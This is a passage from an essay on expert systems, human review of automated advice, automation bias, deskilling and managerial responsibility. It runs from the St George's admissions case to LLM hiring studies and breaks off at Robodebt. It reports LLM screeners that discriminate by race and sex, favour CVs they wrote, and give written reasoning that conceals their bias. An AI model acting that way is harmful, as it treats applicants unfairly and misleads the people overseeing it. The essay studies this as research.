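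The program was a scoring formula modelled on human choices. It was probably not an expert system in the strict sense, but it also aimed to reproduce experts' decisions. It calculated each score from the national application form. The form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. In *Untold History of AI*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Oscar Schwartz (2019) reports that, regardless of academic record, a non-European name could take 15 points off a score and women lost three points on average.

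Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *St George's Medical School* (1988), a government minister's answer in Hansard, records that the school accepted the finding and revised its admissions procedures. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) gives the same figure for non-white applicants alone.

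Sixty is 3% of the applicants but about 12% of the roughly 500 interviews. If those 60 had done as well at interview as other candidates, about 42 of them would have received an offer each year.

The school's overall figures concealed this and made St George's look unusually fair. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge explains that many of these students had entered through clearing, which British universities use to fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-white students and 11% of white students. Many applicants whom the program might have marked down evidently had the grades to get in later.

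The case also shows a weakness in the usual way of testing such programs, which is to compare their answers with experts' answers. This measures how well a program imitates the experts, so a program scores higher if it reproduces a bias they share. The 90–95% correlation was a sign that Franglen had done what he set out to do. Finding the bias required comparing applicants who had similar qualifications but different names.

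### Whether bias is a reason for advice only

The bias at St George's came from the human selectors. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced bias "already in the system". If the school had gone back to having people read the forms and changed nothing else, it would have relied on the same selectors whose decisions had led the program to deduct the points. Bias alone was therefore no reason to prefer them to the program.

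But a program that copies a bias can make it worse in one respect, because it applies the bias consistently. If one selector marked foreign names down heavily and another ignored them, an applicant with a foreign name had some chance of being assessed by the second. A program based on their combined choices would mark every such applicant down by a moderate amount. The same consistency helps such formulas outdo the experts they imitate.

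Defenders of replacement can also point out that written rules are open to inspection. The prejudice in the St George's program was recorded as numbers, which the lecturers could show to the commission. Nobody could have obtained a figure like 15 points from a human selector. A program can also be corrected quickly, since deleting the deductions changes every later decision. However, the medical school would have had to check whether other items on the form, such as the applicant's school, could stand in for race.

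The program could be inspected, but for several years this did not help applicants. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report it. The school said that nobody had raised the matter in its reviews of the program. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that colleagues ostracised him for reporting it and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. The commission recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what such a program contains, that no one person be solely responsible for any stage, and that application forms ask about racial origin so that schools could monitor the results.

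### AI models that screen people

A large language model has no written list of rules, so nobody can find a 15-point deduction by reading it. Researchers can instead test a model for bias by giving it the same CV many times with different names. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) did this with about 361,000 artificial CVs and five models in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. The models generally scored women higher than equally qualified men, and black men lower than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

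Experiments with ordinary employers have found something similar. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. Some of those companies may have used screening software, so the figure may include bias from software as well as from people.

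The direction of the bias depends on the model and the circumstances. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models could infer race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so an employer who read only that would have missed it. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every test by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex.

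Models can also be biased in ways that no human selector would be. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that models favoured CVs they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

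AI companies have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the exact figures may not hold for the models of late 2026. The method still works, and it is easier to use on a program than on a person, because a program can score the same CV a thousand times under different names, while a human selector would soon notice the repetition.

A biased system can bias decisions even if it only gives advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. When people had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases where the bias was severe, even though they were free to choose someone else.

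## Whether a person who receives advice is an effective check

An advice-only rule relies on people to catch expert systems' wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues is one reason to doubt that people will do this. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for systems that meet cases their designers did not foresee. The main objection to the advice-only rule is that if this person misses most of the failures, or often overrules the system when it is right, the organisation would make fewer mistakes by letting the system decide alone.

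### How good a reviewer has to be

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan, and let:

- e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong
- c be the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer catches
- f be the share of the system's right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides

After the review, e(1 − c) of the system's own mistakes remain, and the reviewer has added (1 − e)f new ones. The joint error rate is therefore

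e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The system alone would have an error rate of e, so review reduces the number of mistakes only if

ec > (1 − e)f

Suppose the bank's program is wrong about 5% of applicants. A loan officer catches 40% of its mistakes and wrongly overrides 3% of its right answers. In 10,000 applications, the program makes 500 mistakes, of which she corrects 200 and misses 300. She also wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 right answers. The bank ends up with 585 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.85%, compared with 5% for the program alone.

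This formula restates the earlier requirement that more than half of her interventions be right, which only 200 of her 485 were. It shows how the standard rises as the program improves. If the program is wrong 20% of the time, an officer who wrongly changes 3% of its right answers has to catch more than 12% of its mistakes. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she has to catch more than 57%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she would do more harm than good even if she caught every mistake, because in 10,000 decisions she would correct 100 wrong answers and change 297 right ones.

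The loan officer is also likely to catch a smaller share of mistakes when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewing loan files is a different task, but an officer who has just read 50 correct recommendations may well stop expecting a wrong one.

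The formula counts all mistakes equally, though they are seldom equally serious. If each mistake the officer corrects would have cost the bank £1,000, and each one she introduces costs £500, she saves £200,000 and loses £142,500. The bank may want to keep her even though it makes more mistakes with her. The formula also leaves out what the bank learns from her corrections. XCON's supervisors reported faults that the developers could then remove from the program, so catching one mistake could prevent it in many later orders.

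When there are more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, give an example with invented figures. A decision aid is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice but can't tell right advice from wrong. When she rejects it, she has less time left for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of cases, less often than either alone.

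This figure rises if the user has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the pair is right 66% of the time, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the aid. If the two make their mistakes independently, at least one of them has the right answer in 88% of cases, but the user can't always tell which one.

An expert system's errors are also harder for a reviewer to catch, because its rules usually come from people who think like the reviewer. If an experienced lender overlooks something when stating her rules, another lender from the same bank may overlook it when reviewing the program's output. Lehner and colleagues found that such shared oversights reduced joint performance only slightly in their examples, but still saw them as a reason to doubt that a decision aid should imitate human experts.

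### Experiments with expert systems

A typical expert system of the 1980s asked the user questions, then gave a conclusion for the user to accept or reject. David Woods, a psychologist then at the engineering company Westinghouse, thought that this made people poor reviewers. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, quotes a complaint about programs that lay out electronic circuits. The program connects all but five wires and leaves those to the engineer. Because he doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

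*Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), by Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods, describes how technicians with different amounts of experience used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system directed the tests and the technicians supplied the readings. *Behind Human Error* (1994), a book on accidents that Woods co-wrote, reports that this arrangement worked badly when there were complications, such as an unusual fault, a slip in carrying out an instruction or a bug in the system. Technicians did better when they used their own knowledge of the equipment to keep the search on course than when they only answered the system's questions.

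A technician who has spent half an hour taking readings for a program may have no theory of the fault to compare with the program's conclusion. The study is better evidence of how review fails than of how often, since the researchers observed people using only one system on one kind of equipment.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran a more controlled experiment with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to reroute a plane because of bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route and the computer calculated its time and fuel. The second version could also find a route if the pilot asked for one. The third suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

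The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and in one of the four test cases this led it to suggest flying from Cheyenne to San Antonio between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received them automatically. With so few pilots, a gap at least as large as that between one and four would appear in that direction about 15% of the time even if the automatic suggestion made no difference.

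Some of the pilots who accepted the bad suggestion had thought about it first. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched. Several drew a safer route to the west but rejected it only because they noticed moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. More time would not necessarily have helped these pilots, because they had already considered an alternative and judged it more strictly than the recommendation.

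The same experiment shows why organisations want advice from computers. In another case, 19 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took the better route, north of a storm. Four of the ten who sketched went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind map. Whether the suggestions do more good than harm over a year therefore depends on how often there is weather the program can't handle.

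People also often agree with advice without considering it carefully. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave people wrong advice from an expert system. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time, and 37 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less about the cases and thought them easier. Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people who don't weigh an argument may still accept it because of a cue, such as a source that seems expert.

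People can judge advice differently just because it comes from a computer. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra and two colleagues found that 84 people judged expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. People also thought a problem was easier when an expert system gave the advice as if-then rules. Showing users the rules may therefore not make them more critical, since a neat chain of rules may make a difficult case look simple.

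Dijkstra's result doesn't prove that low effort caused the agreement, because people who found the advice convincing may have seen no reason to work harder. The result also concerns only wrong advice, so a person who rejected every recommendation would have looked like an excellent reviewer, even though they would be useless in a bank because they would reject correct advice too.

### Statistical tools and AI models

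Since about 2020, researchers have run many more experiments on people working with statistical programs and learned models than anyone ran on rule-based systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 of these experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

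This is roughly what we would expect from the error condition. Adding a person helps most when that person knows more than the system, which is also when an organisation has least reason to consider replacing anyone. But the average covers very different tasks, and many of the experiments used members of the public with no training in the work. People working with AI also generally did better than people working without it, so an organisation that would never let a system decide alone could still benefit from its advice.

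Professionals can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. If the reported accuracy rates held across those 40 mammograms, the overall results would be:

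| Reader | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| The suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Only the very experienced radiologists would have been more accurate than the suggestions, and only by about one percentage point. The first column matters as much as the second, because even these radiologists departed from nearly one in five correct suggestions, though some of those departures may reflect reasonable disagreement about a rating. The simulated product was also wrong far more often than one a hospital would be likely to buy, which gave the radiologists more mistakes to correct. If a product erred in only 5% of cases, radiologists who behaved the same way would be much less accurate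 than the product.

Trials with language models have had broadly similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Most of this advantage disappeared when physicians decided what to do with the model's answers. Like the users of ADGAME, the physicians with access to the model did not clearly save time.

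Results since then have been more mixed. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases that required decisions about treatment as well as diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as the model alone, so there was still no clear sign that they had improved on its advice. They also took about two minutes longer per case than physicians without it.

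*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models after training in how to use them. But wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI. Half of the physicians received advice from the model with errors planted in three of six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

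Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring about whether doctors copy the advice they receive. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received this help from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But this result doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, and the notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

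Most of these studies used models that are now old, and current models make fewer mistakes. That makes the condition harder to meet, unless reviewers become less willing to overrule correct advice.

### What happens when people overrule a program at work

Experiments may understate how well people review advice, because no patient or customer suffers if a participant is careless. Studies of real decisions avoid this problem. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. After a company introduced the test, its new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired people who left sooner.

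Reviewers also differ greatly in how well they overrule a program. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than a statistical program when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently by making good use of information that the program lacked. A court could gain by giving these judges more freedom than the rest to overrule the program, although it might have trouble defending that arrangement to the judges.

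The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff use a statistical risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault meant that staff saw the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

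Unlike Dijkstra's participants and many reviewers, the hotline staff learned about the case from sources other than the score. They spoke to the person making the report and could look up the family's records themselves.

### Ways to improve the check

An organisation can try to raise the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, c, without raising the share of right answers they spoil, f. One method is to have the person decide first and then use the program as a critiquing system. Irandoust (2006), in a report for Canada's defence research agency, points out that such a program can work with limited knowledge. Even without any rules for approving loans, the bank's program could warn an officer that she had entered annual pay as monthly pay.

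The best-tested example comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of different red cells and works out which antibodies would explain the reactions. The Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) left this work to the technologist but commented when a step looked wrong, such as ruling out an antibody that the evidence did not exclude. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) found in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* that technologists who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those without computer support.

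Their fuller report, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), adds that the benefit extended to a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. This is encouraging, because expert systems usually do the most harm on such cases. But both papers compare the critiquing system with no support, so they do not show that technologists would have done worse with a system that recommended an answer first. A critiquing system also saves less labour than a recommending one, since a person still has to work through every case.

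Explanations are a cheaper remedy for over-reliance, but their results are less consistent. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

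That last point may explain why some explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. If the loan program reports that an applicant's debts take 2% of her income, the officer can see at once that a figure is probably wrong. A list of 40 weighted factors in favour of the loan would give the officer more to read without making the recommendation easier to check.

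The form of an explanation can matter even to specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several explanation formats shown to radiologists. They diagnosed most accurately when the model explained its reasoning step by step, and less accurately when it listed several possible diagnoses or gave only an answer. Users may also benefit from knowing in general how a system works. Lehner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even a basic understanding of an expert system greatly improved its users' performance.

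A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the system's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this and other ways of making people stop and think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Employees who dislike a safeguard may get around it, perhaps by entering any answer to see the recommendation.

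Making a judgment before seeing the advice can also raise f. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They caught more of its mistakes partly because they had become more attached to their own opinions. With a very accurate system, that attachment could easily leave the organisation worse off.

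Lehner and colleagues suggest that the person should instead predict which cases she can handle well and decide those without seeing the advice. In their example, a user who is right 60% of the time and can predict her own success 70% of the time takes some cases herself and accepts the aid's answer on the rest. Together they are right in 74% of cases, which is better than either alone. The organisation no longer has someone check every answer, but people don't spend time on advice they are not equipped to judge.

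A computer can also select the cases that get more human attention. The MASAI trial tested this on about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In one half of the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those in the highest-risk group, and one radiologist read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced the number of readings by 44%, while the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other half. False alarms were only slightly more common.

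A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the study did not test replacement. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so selection may not explain all of the improvement. A bank that uses a rule-based program to select cases for its officers could also send them a random sample of the rest, to catch some of the problems that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

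These methods don't show whether an organisation's own reviewers meet the condition. For that, the organisation has to measure c and f, which it can do by planting cases with known answers. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The screener learns straight away whether he has missed one. Planting wrong recommendations also makes errors more common in the cases reviewers see, which should keep them more alert. A bank would need to plant right recommendations as well as wrong ones, or its officers would learn to improve their results by rejecting too many.

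### Loss of skill

A person who reviews an expert system's advice well today may not do so in ten years. Woods asked in 1985 how users would acquire or keep the expertise needed to recognise the system's mistakes if they no longer solved the problems themselves. If the loan officer's skill declined so that she caught 20% of the system's mistakes instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, the bank's error rate would rise from 5.85% to 6.85%.

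Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting and information systems, proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998. They argued that people rely more on a decision aid when they have little experience of the task, or when they are experienced but the task is complex, the aid is familiar and it fits their way of thinking. An inexperienced person who relies on an aid designed for experts may follow it without being able to judge it, so the aid dominates the decision. Arnold and Sutton also argued that experts who depend on such aids for many years lose skill, and that their profession develops less new knowledge.

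Most audit firms use software that guides their staff through an audit, so the long-term claim could be tested on auditors. In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008), Carlin Dowling, Stewart Leech and Robyn Moroney compared auditors from firms with more and less restrictive software. Auditors used to the more restrictive kind did less well when they had to identify a client's business risks without the software. This fits the theory, but the firms may also have differed in their hiring and training.

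*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm whose software had automated the management of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The staff became less attentive and gradually lost their understanding of the work, but neither they nor their managers noticed because the software kept running. They discovered the problem when the firm stopped using the software and the staff had to do the work themselves.

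Doctors may lose skill much faster. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the months after. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so changes in workload or in the kinds of patient examined without AI could explain some of the fall.

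Anis Triki and Martin Weisner reviewed the research in *Lessons from the Literature on the Theory of Technology Dominance* (2014) and proposed extending the theory's framework. A more basic objection to the theory is that people can learn from a good adviser. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, but improved markedly after AI programs began to beat the world's best players.

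Go players have an unusual incentive to learn, because they study with the programs and then compete without them. A loan officer uses the program every day and may never need to decide alone. The skill she loses matters if the bank is counting on her to notice when the program is wrong. Otherwise the loss may not matter much, if the program is reliable and she can spend the time on something else, just as few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand.

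Letting the program decide alone would not preserve her skill, since she would get no practice. If she handles 40 applications a day, the bank could instead hide the program's advice on, for example, two of them. This would keep her in practice and show the bank how well she decides on her own.

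## What managers remain responsible for

A bank whose loan officers can no longer tell when the program is wrong must still answer to the people it refuses. Khalil also concluded that managers should not absolve themselves of legal and ethical responsibility when they use expert systems. Whoever is responsible for a decision must explain it, accept blame if the explanation is poor, and try to put things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A manager who knows that a lending rule is unfair and keeps it may deserve blame even if no court would award the applicant compensation.

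### Control, knowledge and role

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for something only if they had some control over it and knew what they were doing, or could reasonably have found out. In a doctoral thesis on harm from autonomous systems, Porter lists four conditions, which are control, knowledge, the capacity to act as a moral agent and some causal part in the harm. Within an organisation, a person's role can also determine who has to explain what went wrong. For example, a night guard has to explain an unlocked door that anyone in the building might have noticed, because checking the doors is the guard's job.

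An expert system can cause harm, but on the usual view it can't be a moral agent. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argue in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992) that responsibility requires intentions, which is why we blame a person who pushes a boulder onto somebody, but not the land if the boulder falls by itself. They use Searle's Chinese room to conclude that computers have no intentions.

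The philosopher Arthur Kuflik left open whether machines think. In *Computers in control* (1999), he describes an accountable person as one who can give reasons, weigh reasons they had overlooked, and apologise or make amends if their reasons turn out to be poor. MYCIN could show a doctor which rule it had used, but it could not consider the doctor's objection to that rule.

So people have to answer for an expert system's decisions. Suppose a bank's lending manager adopted the five-rule loan program, and the bank refuses the applicant who missed two payments while she was in hospital. If the program only advises, the manager controls its rules and trains and supervises the loan officers, so he can make sure one of them has time to telephone her. They will probably tell him about unusual cases too. If the program decides alone, he still controls the rules, the £10,000 limit and whether the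 bank uses the program. But nobody can stop the refusal before it goes out, and he will learn of it only if he has arranged to look at complaints or samples of refusals. His role is the same either way, because the bank has put him in charge of lending.

The manager can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know about her illness. He could have foreseen that some people miss payments for good reasons, and he gave them no way to explain.

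Managers can't foresee everything, though. Kuflik quotes a software engineer who described a module of only 100 lines that had 38 million possible paths, 500,000 of which valid data could follow. No manager could test every path through a large program, so a given surprise may not be the manager's fault. But a manager who knows that surprises are likely has a duty to look for them.

### Delegating and abdicating

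Managers answer for many decisions they did not make themselves, including some that no person made case by case. A lending manager answers for loans that forty officers approved while he was on holiday, and for standing rules, such as a ceiling on loans, that affect applicants he has never heard of. Managers' responsibility for decisions therefore does not, by itself, justify a rule that expert systems may only advise.

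A defender of the rule could reply that a loan officer has a conscience. She can refuse to carry out an unfair instruction, and she shares the blame if she goes along with it, while a program does neither. This difference doesn't make it improper to delegate the decision to a program, but it does give the manager more to check, because nobody below him will object.

Kuflik tried to say when delegating a decision becomes abdicating responsibility for it. He distinguishes six senses of "responsible", and a computer can be responsible in some of the weaker ones, such as the sense in which a heart is responsible for pumping blood. People must keep what he calls oversight responsibility, the job of reviewing how someone or something else performs and stepping in if the performance is bad.

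People can oversee a machine by overriding a single decision or by withdrawing its authority altogether. Kuflik's main example is a computer that flies a passenger jet more reliably than a pilot. It might be unreasonable for the pilot to override it in the hope of saving 5% of the fuel, but it would be absurd to let it fly into a mountain. A machine that does better overall can still do worse in emergencies that people easily recognise, so he would usually let trained people take over in those. He accepts that in rare cases it might be better to give up even this power. Even then, people must review the machine's performance from time to time and be ready to withdraw its authority, much as a patient who trusts a doctor's judgement would still leave if the doctor turned up drunk.

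On this view, a bank may let its program refuse loans without involving an officer, as long as someone checks the results and can switch the program off. Kuflik thought Moor probably agreed with him, despite Moor's example of the cars, because Moor also wanted people to keep questioning a computer's competence.

How well Kuflik's condition limits harm depends on how soon reviews find faults. Suppose the program refuses 800 people a month, 40 of them because of a faulty rule. A monthly review that finds the fault limits the harm to about 40 people, whereas an annual one may let it reach 480.

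Organisations can also give up responsibility for decisions to a system that only advises. Friedman and Kahn discuss APACHE, a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support from patients in intensive care. Hospitals were not yet using it for this in 1992. If it switched off the equipment itself, staff could distance themselves from the decision to end a life, and at least some of its developers wanted it only to advise. But Friedman and Kahn imagine that after years of good advice, staff might come to act on its recommendations almost automatically. Even an experienced physician would find it hard to disagree, because that would mean challenging the medical community that trusted it. The model would then in effect be making the decision, even though its official role was still to advise.

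This was a prediction, and they offered no evidence that it had happened with APACHE. They did cite a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, in which operators expected an expert system to know about faults in the cooling system without being told, even though their instructors had explained its limitations. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* similarly argues that the design of systems that can harm people may create a "moral buffer", which lets users feel detached from what they do. Managers who introduce an advisory system are therefore responsible for how people use it as well as for the instructions they give.

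### When blame reaches nobody, or the wrong person

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that computing makes it easy for everyone to avoid blame. She called one cause "the problem of many hands". An experienced lender suggested the 30% limit, a knowledge engineer wrote it as a rule, a supplier sold the engine, the manager approved the program and a clerk typed in the applicant's pay. If the bank wrongly refuses her a loan, each of them can blame somebody else, a bug or the computer.

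A person can be fully to blame for their part in a mistake even when others are also to blame. A clerk can be fully answerable for a typing error, and the manager for having nobody check the entries. The practical difficulty is finding out who did what, and an organisation can reduce it by deciding in advance who must answer for the overall result.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there might be nobody who can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. He thought the maker or operator of a machine can justly bear responsibility only for what they can control and predict, and a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can act in ways they can neither control nor predict. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important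 meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

Matthias did not extend his argument about a responsibility gap to ordinary expert systems, because their knowledge consists of explicit symbols that people can inspect and correct at any time. That is a little optimistic about a system with thousands of rules. Still, once a bad result has come to light, someone can trace the rules that produced it, and a manager who leaves them in place cannot use a responsibility gap as an excuse.

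Even for learning machines, Matthias may have set too strict a condition for responsibility. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, a company that installs a lift knowing that it will learn by trial and error can answer for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem. By 2023 Matthias was more concerned with power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

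Someone who had little control can also be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a study of accidents with complex automated systems, Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

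A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case suggests that an operator in a "crumple zone", who takes the blame when an automated system fails, isn't always innocent. The complaint is that the people who designed the operator's job escape blame.

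Elish's account raises a problem for the advice-only rule, which guarantees that somebody will always be in the crumple zone. If the program decides alone and wrongly refuses an applicant, the manager can blame only the people who built it. If it advises, a loan officer signs the refusal, and the manager can say that she was free to overrule the program. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she had the authority, information, time and competence to overrule it. The manager largely controls all four, so he has to answer for the decision if he did not provide them.

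### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tested many of these excuses. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a computer program to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, by comparing what they had told the benefits agency with their tax records. The program was not an expert system, but it also applied a fixed rule to individual cases.

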